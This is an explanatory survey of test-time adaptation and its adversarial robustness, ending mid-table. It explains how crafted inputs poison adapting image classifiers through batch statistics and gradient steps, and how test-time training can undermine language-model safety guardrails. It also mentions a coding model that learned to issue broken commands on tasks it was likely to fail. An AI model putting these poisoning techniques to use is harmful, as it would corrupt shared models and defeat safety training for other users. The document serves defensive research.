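# Adversarial robustness of test-time adaptation, from image classifiers to self-updating language models

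## Models that keep learning after release

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means updating a model's parameters or internal statistics while the model is in use, with the unlabelled inputs it receives as training data. Researchers who work on language models mostly use the term test-time training (TTT), for adaptation by gradient steps on a loss computed from the test input or from data supplied with it. These methods were developed to keep models accurate when conditions change after release. Because the model learns from its inputs, anyone who can send inputs has some influence over how the model changes. Research on adversarial robustness tries to measure and limit that influence.

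Developers ordinarily train a model on a fixed collection of examples, freeze it and then release it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this sequence train-then-infer. Processing inputs after release does not change the model, so attackers cannot use those inputs to alter it.

Training fits a model to the patterns in one collection of data, including accidents of how people assembled it. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong, He and colleagues (2023) describe image collections whose curators choose clean backgrounds and crop each picture to its central object. Images from a car's camera in fog have neither property. This mismatch between training data and live inputs is called distribution shift, and it can cause many more errors. In *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under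 Distribution Shifts*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained a 26-layer network that mislabelled 8.9% of the ordinary test images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested a similar network on CIFAR-10 images heavily corrupted with artificial noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion, and it mislabelled 40.8% of them. The error fell to 14.3% when the network updated itself on those same images without labels.

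Language models have their own versions of the problem. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, give as examples specialist terms from fields such as medicine and agriculture, along with dialects and slang. *Mind the Gap* (2021) describes how a model trained on documents from before 2018 also risks going out of date between retrainings. Collecting and labelling fresh data would fix much of this, but it is slow, and the model has to keep answering in the meantime.

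### The update rule

One line covers all the methods:

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), x(t))

Here θ(t) stands for the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The input arriving at step t is x(t). The update rule U takes the current parameters and a new input and returns the next parameters. For a frozen model, U returns θ(t).

In most methods U is a gradient step. A loss is a number that scores how badly the model does at some task on a given input, and its gradient gives, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The step moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

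θ(t+1) = θ(t) − α∇ℓ(x(t); θ(t))

The learning rate α scales each update. Suppose a toy model has one parameter, an estimate of how bright its images are, and its loss is half the squared difference between the estimate and the current image's brightness. The gradient is then the estimate minus the brightness. If the estimate is 0.5, the image has brightness 0.9 and α is 0.1, one update moves the estimate to 0.54. Ten such images in a row move it from 0.5 to about 0.76. Someone who chooses the images can therefore steer the estimate without any access to the software.

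During ordinary training, the loss measures how far the model's answer is from the correct one. Live inputs come without correct answers, so designers use a loss they can compute from the input alone. Sun and colleagues rotate the image and train the model to predict the angle. Wang and colleagues minimise the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p over the probabilities the model gives to each class, which is low when the model is confident. Hu and colleagues minimise perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each successive token (a word or piece of a word). Perplexity is higher when the model predicts the text poorly. Another option is to train on a pseudo-label, the model's own prediction treated as the correct answer. If that prediction is wrong, the update makes the model more confident in the mistake.

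All of these rely on the assumption that reducing the substitute loss also improves performance on the real task. Sun and colleagues proved that it does for a simple class of models when, roughly speaking, the gradients of the two losses point in similar directions. The basic update rule does not check whether this holds for a particular input, and an attacker can look for inputs where it fails.

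Methods also differ in how much of the model they change. Wang and colleagues adjust under 1% of the parameters. For language models, a common choice is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the main model stays fixed. The adapter is usually of a type called LoRA. Training an adapter takes fewer computing resources than training the whole model, makes updates easy to discard and, as Hu and colleagues found, is less likely to erase what the model had already learned.

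The order of updating and predicting determines whether a poisoned input (one crafted to change the model through its update) takes effect immediately or only on later inputs. Sun and colleagues' method updates the model before predicting, so an input affects its own prediction. In the default version of Tent, the gradient step follows the prediction and takes effect on the next batch of inputs.

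### Three kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, which happens at the deployment stage, the attacker alters an input so that a fixed model gets it wrong, often by changing an image so slightly that a person sees no difference. A jailbreak, a closely related attack on language models, is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Neither attack changes the model's parameters.

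Data poisoning happens during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples, and the damage affects everyone who uses the released model. The earliest known case, from 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, the attacker planted spam full of words from legitimate mail, and filters trained on it began to block legitimate messages.

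Poisoning through live updates belongs partly to each stage, because the attacker sends inputs to a released model, as in evasion, and the update rule trains on them, as in data poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues describe a precursor in industrial plants, where operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation because sensor readings drift over the years. If an attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while that data is being collected, the retrained detector may later miss the real attack.

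Researchers disagree about whether live poisoning is easier than poisoning training data. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, consider it easier to carry out in practice, since the attacker needs access only to unlabelled test data. Cong and colleagues consider it harder to make work. A training run passes over its poisoned examples many times and adjusts the whole model, whereas a live update typically uses each input once, adjusts a fraction of the parameters, and is also influenced by other people's harmless inputs. The two views are compatible, since an attacker can gain access more easily and still achieve less with each poisoned input. Which kind of poisoning is easier in a given system depends largely on how long the updates last.

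### Persistence scope

Persistence scope is how long an update lasts and which users it affects. Under episodic scope, the system restores the original parameters after each request. Sun and colleagues do this in the standard version of their method. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) likewise studies language models that take a few gradient steps, answer, and then reset. Under session scope, the changes last for one conversation. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026) models a chat service that starts each session with a blank adapter, trains it on every user message after replying, and deletes it when the session ends. Under shared scope, a single evolving set of parameters serves all users.

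With episodic or session updates, an attacker mostly changes the model for their own requests. The danger resembles that of a jailbreak, because the attacker gets help that the model would otherwise have refused, and any victims are outside the service.

There are exceptions. If a user pastes in a document that somebody else wrote and the system trains on it, the document's author can influence the user's answer. Image methods often update on a batch, a group of inputs processed together, and a batch can mix inputs from several users. Wu and colleagues exploited this with an attacker who controls 5% of the images in a batch. The update recomputes the model's internal averages over all the images. On corrupted pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the model gave an untouched image the attacker's chosen label in more than 92% of attempts. An update that lasted for only one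 batch would still have affected the other users in it. The attacker could read the model's parameters and everyone else's images, which is a strong assumption.

Shared updates put other users at risk even without such a coincidence of timing. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) treats this as the typical case, with an attacker and ordinary users querying the same online model. Cong and colleagues tested an attacker who can send images to such a model but cannot see its parameters or outputs. The model trained on each image through the rotation task, and ten poisoned images reduced its accuracy from 76.20% to 41.83%.

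Some commercial systems have something close to shared scope. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding-tool company Cursor turned users' reactions into reward signals for its Composer model, updated the weights and shipped a new version as often as every five hours. Composer was updated less often than a model that adapts to each input, and it learned from feedback as well as from inputs. Every version had to pass a set of evaluations before release. Jackson and colleagues report no attack, but they describe how a flaw in the training signal caused bad behavior without one. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, and training then produced a model that issued broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

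### Measures and the frozen baseline

The basic measure for image classifiers is accuracy, the share of inputs that the model labels correctly, or the error rate, the share it labels incorrectly. When updates are shared, the most informative measure is accuracy on other people's inputs. In image papers, "attack success rate" sometimes means the error rate on those inputs and sometimes means the share of chosen targets that receive the attacker's label.

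In language-model work, attack success rate (ASR) means the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully. Because a model's answers vary randomly, researchers also report ASR@10, which counts a request if any of ten sampled answers is harmful. The two measures are not interchangeable. Feng and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. With updates switched off, 14.3% of all sampled answers were harmful, but ASR@10 was only 20%, because the harmful answers all came from the same 20 requests. On average, about seven in ten answers to those requests were harmful. With updates on, the share of harmful answers rose to 27.6% and ASR@10 to 51%, so the updating model gave harmful answers to some requests that the frozen model had refused every time.

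Another language model usually grades the answers, which introduces errors. A model overtrained on a single prompt may produce gibberish that opens with a compliant phrase. Antonelli and colleagues gave 50 such outputs to a standard judge, which classed every one as unsafe, and they found that this flaw can inflate ASR by up to 13 percentage points. They therefore count only answers that are both coherent and harmful. Feng and colleagues instead require a score of at least 7 out of 10 from their judge, so small differences between the two papers' figures mean little.

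Guard models are separate classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs. Evaluating them requires two measures. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs the guard flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful inputs it passes. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can be a nuisance. If one request in a thousand is malicious, a rate of 2% yields about twenty false alarms for each attack.

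None of these numbers alone isolates the effect of updating. A series of messages that leads up to a harmful request can jailbreak even a model that never changes, because the model rereads the whole conversation each time it answers. Researchers therefore run a frozen baseline, which is the same model given the same inputs with updates switched off. On the open model Qwen3-8B, Feng and colleagues measured an ASR of 72% with updates, taking one answer per request. The frozen baseline reached 59%, so updating accounts for 13 points. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions give different replies along the way, and those replies become part of the conversation.

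Updates can also do harm without an attacker. Wang and colleagues adapted a classifier trained on handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, and its error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. An experimenter therefore needs a control run, in which the model updates only on clean inputs, to attribute a drop in accuracy to poisoning.

### History

*Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea to a 2010 proposal by Mikolov and colleagues for language models that take a gradient step on each stretch of text after predicting it. The 2017 paper's refined version cut a strong model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 66.1 to 44.3. For images, Sun and colleagues introduced test-time training in 2019 (conference version 2020), and Wang and colleagues introduced entropy minimisation in 2020 (conference version 2021). The first poisoning papers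 came more than three years after the first of these image methods, from Wu and colleagues in January 2023 and Cong and colleagues that August. Work on large language models picked up in 2025 and 2026. Hu and colleagues trained adapters on incoming text, while Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), who see "train then deploy" as a fundamental limit, updated part of a model's existing weights in *In-Place Test-Time Training*. By July 2026 the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) had found 87 papers on weight updates during deployment. Attacks on large language models followed the first of these methods by about a year. Antonelli and colleagues published attacks on episodic updates in May 2026, and Feng, Qu and colleagues published their session attack that November.

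## How image classifiers adapt to the inputs they receive

Published adaptation methods for image classifiers use four update rules, often in combination. The simplest recomputes some of the model's internal averages on the incoming images. The other three take gradient steps on the entropy of the predictions, on pseudo-labels, or on a side task such as predicting an image's rotation.

### Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics

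Each layer of an image classifier produces many channels, grids of numbers that respond to some visual feature such as an edge or a texture. Many networks follow these layers with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel in two stages:

x̄ = (x − μ)/σ, then x′ = γx̄ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. A frozen model takes μ and σ from its training data. Fog or sensor noise changes a channel's typical values, so the old μ and σ no longer normalise them correctly, and every later layer receives values outside the range it learned to handle.

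Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blend the old statistics with those of the current batch:

μ = (N·μ_train + n·μ_batch)/(N + n)

The layer computes the variance with the same formula. Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N is the number of images the training statistics count for. If the training mean is 0, a batch of 8 images has a mean of 3, and N is 16, the layer uses a mean of 1. This method computes no gradients and changes no learned weights. When N was 0, ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, needed about 8 images per batch to beat the frozen baseline, and the gains levelled off at 16 to 32 images. When N was 16, adapting to even a single image helped.

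The rule assumes that the shift mainly affects the means and variances of the channels, and that the batch is a representative sample of current conditions.

### Minimising entropy

Tent keeps the recomputed statistics and adds a gradient step on γ and β, where H is the average entropy of the predictions in the batch:

γ ← γ − α ∂H/∂γ, β ← β − α ∂H/∂β

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on corrupted images, confident predictions were more often correct and entropy was higher when corruption was more severe. The method therefore assumes that the model's top prediction is correct often enough that increasing the model's confidence in it helps on average.

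Suppose a model gives an image probabilities of 0.5 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for deer. The entropy is 1.03, close to the three-class maximum of 1.10. To keep the arithmetic short, let the step act directly on the three scores that the model converts into probabilities, instead of on γ and β. Gradient descent then changes the score of class k by

α·p_k·(log p_k + H)

With α set to 1, the cat score rises by 0.168, the dog score falls by 0.052 and the deer score falls by 0.116. The new probabilities are 0.561 for cat, 0.270 for dog and 0.169 for deer, and the entropy drops to 0.98. Five such steps raise the probability of cat to about 0.88 and lower that of dog to about 0.07. The formula uses only the model's own probabilities, so the result is the same whichever animal is in the picture. The steps improve the prediction if the picture shows a cat, but if it shows a dog, they reduce the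 probability of the correct answer from 0.30 to about 0.07.

The entropy loss for a single image can be minimised trivially by putting all the probability on one class. Wang and colleagues guard against this by optimising over a whole batch, so that any change to the shared γ and β has to suit many images. This makes a trivial solution harder to reach but still possible, because a model that gives every image the same label with complete confidence also has zero entropy.

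### Pseudo-labels and a slower teacher

The simplest form of pseudo-labelling takes a step to reduce −log p(ŷ), where ŷ is the model's most probable class. In the example above, this raises the cat score by 0.5 and lowers the others by 0.3 and 0.2, which moves the scores in the same direction as the entropy step, but further. The method works only while most pseudo-labels are correct.

A common way to get steadier labels is to keep two copies of the model, a student that learns quickly and a teacher that changes slowly. The best-known example is CoTTA, from Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, a different group from the one behind Tent. The student minimises −Σ q_c log p_c, where q_c is the teacher's probability for class c and p_c is its own. The teacher then moves slightly towards the student:

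θ_teacher ← m·θ_teacher + (1 − m)·θ_student

Most methods set m to 0.999, so a single student update changes the teacher by a thousandth as much as it changes the student. When the original model has low confidence in an image, CoTTA also averages the teacher's predictions over 32 randomly altered copies of the image. CoTTA updates all the weights and uses the teacher's prediction as the final output.

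RoTTA, published in 2023, is a variant for streams in which some classes dominate for a while. According to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), it trains from a memory bank that holds a balanced mix of classes and uses a more robust form of batch normalisation. RoTTA also relies on pseudo-labels, using them to balance the memory bank because the true classes are not provided.

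### Training on a side task

Test-time training, in the form Sun and colleagues gave it, needs a network with shared lower layers θ_e and two branches above them. One branch, θ_m, names the object, and the other, θ_s, predicts whether the image has a rotation of 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The developer first trains everything on the sum of the two losses, l_m(x, y; θ_m, θ_e) + l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e). After release only the rotation loss is available, and the update is

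θ_e ← θ_e − α∇l_s(x; θ_s, θ_e)

The classification branch does not change, but it receives different features from the layers below. The standard, episodic version takes ten steps on random crops and flips of one image. The online version takes one step per image and keeps each update. Unlike the other three rules, this rule requires control over the original training, so it cannot adapt a network that someone else has already trained.

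Test-time training also requires a side task related to the main one. On frames from video clips, updating raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% and on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6%, but accuracy on airplanes stayed at 70.2%. Sun and colleagues suggest that predicting rotation is less meaningful for airplanes. *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* (2022) replaces rotation with reconstruction, in which the network fills in hidden patches of the image. A later method, Continual-MAE, hides the patches the model is least certain about and reconstructs their edge patterns instead of the raw pixels.

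### Why a prediction depends on other inputs

A frozen classifier always gives the same image the same label, but a classifier that normalises with the statistics of the test batch may not. Suppose a channel has the value 3 for some image. If the channel has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 across the batch, normalisation turns the value into 2. If the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is still 1, the value becomes −2. The other images in the batch can therefore change an image's label even if no weight has changed. Sun and colleagues avoided this by using group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image.

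Gradient updates add a dependence on the past. Written out in full, the parameters at step t are

θ(t) = θ(0) − α[∇ℓ(x(0); θ(0)) + … + ∇ℓ(x(t−1); θ(t−1))]

Each earlier input contributes a term that depends on the parameters left by the inputs before it, so the order of the inputs also matters. With an averaged teacher, the original weights' share of the teacher also shrinks with each update. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) shows that this share is mⁿ after n updates, where m is the fraction of the teacher kept at each update. At m = 0.999, it is 37% after 1,000 updates and under 1% after 5,000. Episodic scope removes the dependence on earlier inputs.

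### Gains on corrupted images

The standard tests are CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 kinds of artificial corruption at five severities to ordinary test images. The early results are old, but they compare all four rules on equal terms. In 2020, Wang and colleagues found that Tent cut the error on severely corrupted CIFAR-10-C images from 40.8% to 14.3%. On the same images, the error was 15.7% with pseudo-labels, 17.5% with the rotation task and 17.3% with recomputed statistics alone, so recomputing the statistics, the simplest rule, was enough to get most of the improvement. On ImageNet-C, averaged over severities, a frozen ResNet-50 had an error of 60.8% that year. Recomputed statistics reduced it to 49.3%, and Tent to 44.0%.

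Later work mostly uses a harder protocol, in which the corruptions arrive one after another at full severity and the model never resets. In the July 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues, the lowest CIFAR-10-C error is 12.6%, for Continual-MAE, and the lowest ImageNet-C error is 54.8%, compared with 82.0% for the frozen model. Both of these lowest errors come from methods that predate 2025. The survey takes its figures from other publications, and some differ from the originals. For example, it lists CoTTA's error on ImageNet-C as 56.2%, but Wang, Fink and colleagues reported 63.0%.

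Much of the gain is also specific to older networks that normalise across a batch of images. Vision transformers, now a common design, normalise within each image, so they have no batch statistics to correct. In tests by Sójka and colleagues on a long ImageNet-C stream, the best teacher-student method raised a vision transformer's accuracy only from 39.8% to 43.5%, even with a learning rate chosen using the true labels. With ResNet-50, several methods doubled the frozen model's accuracy of 18.0%. Larger training sets also reduce the benefit. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing statistics no longer helped a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

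Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. Some methods apply familiar rules to these models. BATCLIP adapts both the image and text encoders, while SAT keeps the text side fixed as an anchor. According to Maharana and colleagues, updating models with billions of parameters on live inputs still takes too much computation, so other methods change only the prompt or train nothing at all. For example, TDA keeps a cache of information from earlier test images and uses it to classify new ones, so its answers depend on earlier inputs even though its weights never change. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (late 2026) continues in this direction, while *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2026) deals with adapting selectively. This area has no agreed counterpart to ImageNet-C, so it is hard to say how much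 the methods gain overall.

### Collapse without an attacker

All four rules can fail on harmless inputs. The worst outcome is collapse, in which the model's probability of predicting some classes falls to zero even though those classes still occur in the stream. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), who define collapse this way in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, consider it irreversible unless the operator restores the original weights.

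Over 20 passes through the CIFAR-10-C corruptions, RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% to 70.3%, exceeding the frozen model's 43.5% on the seventh pass. By the last pass, the model labelled almost every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". Classes that had similar internal features at the start were the most likely to merge.

Hoang and colleagues showed the mechanism in a small simulation. They drew data from two bell curves centred on 0 and 2, and the classifier started with the correct centres and re-estimated them from its own labels. At each step, they took the points it had correctly assigned to the second class and relabelled 10% of them as the first. These errors pulled the first class's centre towards 2, so the classifier assigned still more points to that class, until a single wide curve centred on 1 covered all the data. Without the relabelling, the classifier stayed accurate.

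Real streams produce such errors when conditions keep changing. Wang, Fink and colleagues ran Tent on the 15 corruptions of CIFAR-100-C, the 100-class version, in sequence, and its error rose from 37.2% on the first to 90.4% on the last. The last corruption was milder than the first, since the frozen model's error was 73.0% on the first and 41.2% on the last.

Researchers disagree about whether an averaged teacher prevents this. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues recommend teacher-student methods as the default where memory allows, and credit CoTTA and RoTTA with long-term stability. Sójka and colleagues argue that averaging only delays the damage, because the teacher absorbs the student's errors and then produces worse labels. Over 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, a student trained on CoTTA's loss alone had a mean accuracy of 7.9% with an averaged teacher and 31.3% with a fixed one. Sójka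 and colleagues' position has better support because it rests on long runs designed to test the question, and RoTTA's decline in Hoang and colleagues' tests fits it. Maharana and colleagues also note that large, well-mixed batches of 200 images made some teacher-student results look better.

However, freezing the teacher cut the full CoTTA method's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4% on the same stream, in batches of 64.

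Batch size can strongly affect accuracy. When Sójka and colleagues fed CoTTA that stream in batches of 10, its accuracy fell from 52.8% to 3.8%. Smaller batches give noisier statistics and lead to more updates for the same number of images.

Correlated batches are just as harmful. Consecutive frames from a car's camera tend to show the same kinds of object, so the batch statistics partly reflect those objects instead of the weather. CoTTA's error was 16.2% on well-mixed CIFAR-10-C images. When Hoang and colleagues grouped the images so that a few classes dominated each batch, its error was 82.2% on the first pass, nearly twice that of the frozen model.

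### Methods for keeping updates stable

Several methods try to contain these failures. Their designers had accidental errors in mind, and resistance to deliberate poisoning is a separate question.

EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), is selective about which images it learns from. It skips those with entropy above a threshold, such as the cat-or-dog image in the worked example, and those that are redundant. A confident mistake still gets through. EATA therefore also adds a penalty to the loss,

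Σ ω_i(θ_i − θ_i(0))²

where ω_i estimates how much the model's ordinary predictions depend on weight i. To calculate these estimates, according to *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), the original model labels a small set of images from familiar conditions before adaptation starts. An operator has to have such images available.

SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), keeps the entropy filter and changes the step itself. It solves

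min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ r of H(x; θ + δ)

SAR finds the small change δ to the weights that raises entropy the most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies it to the current weights. This steers the model towards flat regions, where nearby weights give similar entropy and one bad gradient does less harm. SAR also tracks a running average of the entropy and restores the original weights if the average drops too low, since near-certainty about everything is a symptom of collapse. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) adds penalties on the model's internal features, because these can degenerate as well.

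CoTTA restores a random part of the model at every step:

W ← M⊙W(0) + (1 − M)⊙W

M is a random mask that selects each weight with probability 0.01, so a given weight returns to its original value about once every 100 steps. Restoring weights this way lowered the error on the CIFAR-10-C sequence from 17.4% to 16.2%.

Hoang and colleagues' own method, persistent TTA (PeTTA), restricts updates more as the model's features drift further from their original values. For each class, it measures the squared distance d² between the current average features and the original ones, scaled by their original variance, and converts it to g = 1 − exp(−d²). It then averages g over the classes it has just predicted to get ḡ, multiplies the penalty for leaving the original weights by ḡ, and multiplies the teacher's update rate by 1 − ḡ. If d² is 0.1 for every predicted class, the teacher updates at 90% of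 its normal rate, and if d² is 2, at 14%. Another loss keeps the predictions close to the original model's. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, PeTTA's error fell from 65.3% to 60.2%, while RoTTA's reached 99.6%. PeTTA needs feature statistics from the original conditions, and Hoang and colleagues say it cannot guarantee that errors will stop accumulating.

Sójka and colleagues compared these methods on five long streams. The table gives average accuracy and includes *RDumb* (2023), which restores the original model at regular intervals.

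| Method | Batches of 10 | Batches of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline | 36.4% | 36.4% |
| Recomputed statistics only | 42.1% | 46.4% |
| Tent | 14.5% | 17.4% |
| CoTTA | 16.9% | 42.7% |
| RoTTA | 39.3% | 38.1% |
| SAR | 44.1% | 49.6% |
| PeTTA | 46.3% | 46.6% |
| EATA | 47.6% | 50.5% |
| RDumb | 46.2% | 53.3% |

With the larger batches, regular resets beat every more elaborate method in the table, but the ranking depends on the stream. On Hoang and colleagues' class-grouped ImageNet-C stream, RDumb's average error was 72.8% against PeTTA's 60.5%, and EATA, which does well in the table, ended at 99.0%. The two papers' results for PeTTA also conflict. On a long stream of gradually blending corruptions, Hoang and colleagues measured its accuracy at about 36%, while Sójka and colleagues measured about 13%, which is below the frozen model's.

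## How crafted images corrupt the adaptation of image classifiers

An attacker can make an adapting classifier mislabel an unaltered image by changing other images. The changed images affect the statistics and weights that the model applies to the whole batch, and sometimes to later batches.

### The two-level objective

Wu and colleagues describe the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. In terms of the update rule U, the attacker solves

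min over X_mal of L_attack(θ′), where θ′ = U(θ, X_mal ∪ X_ben)

X_mal is the set of poisoned images, and X_ben is the set of other people's images in the same batch. The inner problem is the model's own update, which lowers a loss such as entropy. The outer problem is the attacker's search for images that make the updated model θ′ behave as the attacker wants.

L_attack depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack it is −log p(y′ | x_target; θ′), which is low when the model gives one untouched image, x_target, the attacker's chosen label y′. In an indiscriminate attack it is Σ log p(y_i | x_i; θ′), summed over the benign images with their correct labels, so minimising it lowers the probabilities the model assigns to those labels. For a stealthy targeted attack, Wu and colleagues add the ordinary classification loss on the other benign images, weighted by ω, to the targeted loss so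 that the model still classifies those images correctly.

Solving the full problem is slow because the attacker adjusts the pixels in many small steps, and each step requires running the model's update and differentiating through it. But most adaptation methods take only one small gradient step per batch, so γ and β barely change. Wu and colleagues therefore treat γ and β as fixed and let only the batch statistics respond to the poisoned images. This leaves a single-level problem that ordinary gradient descent can solve. Solving the full problem took about ten times as long and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point.

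With this shortcut, the attacker does not need to know which loss the model trains on, but it works less well when the gradient step it ignores is large. With five poisoned images in a batch of 200 from ImageNet-C, raising Tent's learning rate fivefold lowered the attack's success rate from 75.7% to 52.0%.

### One crafted value among eight

Suppose seven benign images have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 in some channel. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.76. An attacker adds an eighth image with the value 9, which raises the mean to 2 and the standard deviation to 2.74. Every benign image now has a different normalised value:

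| Original value | Normalised without the crafted image | Normalised with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.32 | −0.73 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 0 |

Many networks next replace negative values with zero. If γ is 1 and β is 0, then without the crafted image the channel passes 1.32 to the next layer for the two images with the value 2, and zero for the other five. With the crafted image in the batch, it passes zero for all seven, so later layers can no longer use this channel to tell them apart.

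If m of the n values in a batch lie a distance L above the benign mean, the batch mean rises by mL/n, which is 1 × 8/8 = 1 in the example. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single value can move the mean arbitrarily far, whereas the median stays within the benign range as long as crafted values are a minority. In the example, the median is still 1.

In a real network, the attacker controls pixels, which have a limited range, and cannot simply set a channel to 9. They can still follow the gradient. If a crafted image's value in one channel rises slightly, the target image's normalised value changes at the rate

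−(1 + z_target·z_mal)/(nσ)

where z_target and z_mal are the two images' normalised values. One image's influence shrinks as the batch size n grows, but the influences of several poisoned images add up, so the poisoned share of the batch should matter more than the number of poisoned images. Wu and colleagues' results fit this. They kept the share at 10% and varied the batch size from 10 to 200. On CIFAR-10-C, targeted attacks on a model that only recomputes its statistics succeeded in 55% to 61% of trials at every size. On ImageNet-C, one poisoned image in a batch of ten succeeded every time.

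### Attacks within a batch

In their main tests, Wu and colleagues attacked six adaptation methods using batches of 200 moderately corrupted images. The attacker could read the model's current weights and everyone else's images. In each targeted trial, the attacker tried to force a random label on a random benign image. The table gives the share of trials in which the model assigned that label. Its last column gives the range over four pseudo-label methods.

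| Images | Poisoned share | Recomputed statistics only | Tent | Pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.9% | 23.2% | 23.2–25.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.5% | 45.7% | 45.7–49.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.8% | 83.9% | 82.9–86.9% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 46.8% | 26.4% | 26.1–32.1% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.7% | 72.8% | 71.6–87.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 100% | 100% | 99.9–100% |
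| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.8% | 75.7% | 57.9–69.9% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.5% | 98.7% | 92.8–96.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Models that only recompute their statistics were the easiest to attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this to their shortcut attack, which exploits only the statistics. That is probably not the whole reason, because the full two-level attack also accounts for the gradient step, yet it was no more successful than the shortcut against Tent or the pseudo-label methods.

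Success also depended on the type of corruption. With five poisoned images per batch on ImageNet-C, the attack on recomputed statistics succeeded in every trial on out-of-focus images, but in only 48% of trials on brightened images, which the model handles well. The attack therefore tends to work best in the poor conditions that adaptation is meant for.

Indiscriminate attacks raised the error on benign images. Poisoning 20% of the batch raised Tent's error from 10.5% to 27.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 33.3% to 54.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, poisoning 10% of the batch raised it from 45.5% to 75.0%. A frozen ResNet-50 has an error of roughly 60% on ImageNet-C, so the model under attack would have done better without adapting.

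The attacker can also limit the loss of accuracy on other images. In a stealthy targeted attack on CIFAR-10-C with 40 poisoned images, the success rate stayed above 75% while accuracy on the other benign images fell by only about two percentage points.

In most of these tests the poisoned images could look like anything, so a person checking the inputs might notice them. Wu and colleagues therefore also tested almost invisible changes, altering each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. On ImageNet-C, 32 such images per batch gave the attack a success rate near 100%. They also disguised the changes as snow or fog and put the images into batches with the same weather. With 20 poisoned images per batch, the attack succeeded in 60–68% of trials in snow and 72–84% in fog.

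Access to other people's images helped the attacker but was not essential. Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who had to use similar images from the training set instead. On ImageNet-C images with artificial noise, the attack's success rate against Tent dropped from 92% to 52% with five poisoned images, but only from 100% to 92% with ten. The assumption that the attacker can read the model's current weights is more contentious, and *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* rejects it as unrealistic.

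### Poisoning a shared model over time

Much of the harm in Wu and colleagues' attack comes from statistics that the model discards after each batch. Cong and colleagues instead studied damage that accumulates in a shared model. Their attacker wants to lower accuracy for everyone who uses the model. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or outputs, but knows which adaptation method it uses and has images similar to its training data.

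For three of the four methods, the attacker trains a separate classifier, called a surrogate, and crafts images that produce a high adaptation loss on it. The attacker then sends those images to the real model. The attack worked even when the surrogate had a different architecture from the real model and was trained on different images.

The methods were test-time training with the rotation task (TTT), Tent, DUA and RPL. DUA keeps a running average of the batch-normalisation statistics and takes no gradient steps. RPL trains on pseudo-labels with a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The results below come from different networks and test images, so they are only roughly comparable.

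| Method | What the update changes | Poisoned images | Number sent | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | All shared lower layers | Rotation is hard to predict | 100 | Down 36.9 points to 27.0% on blurred CIFAR-10 images |
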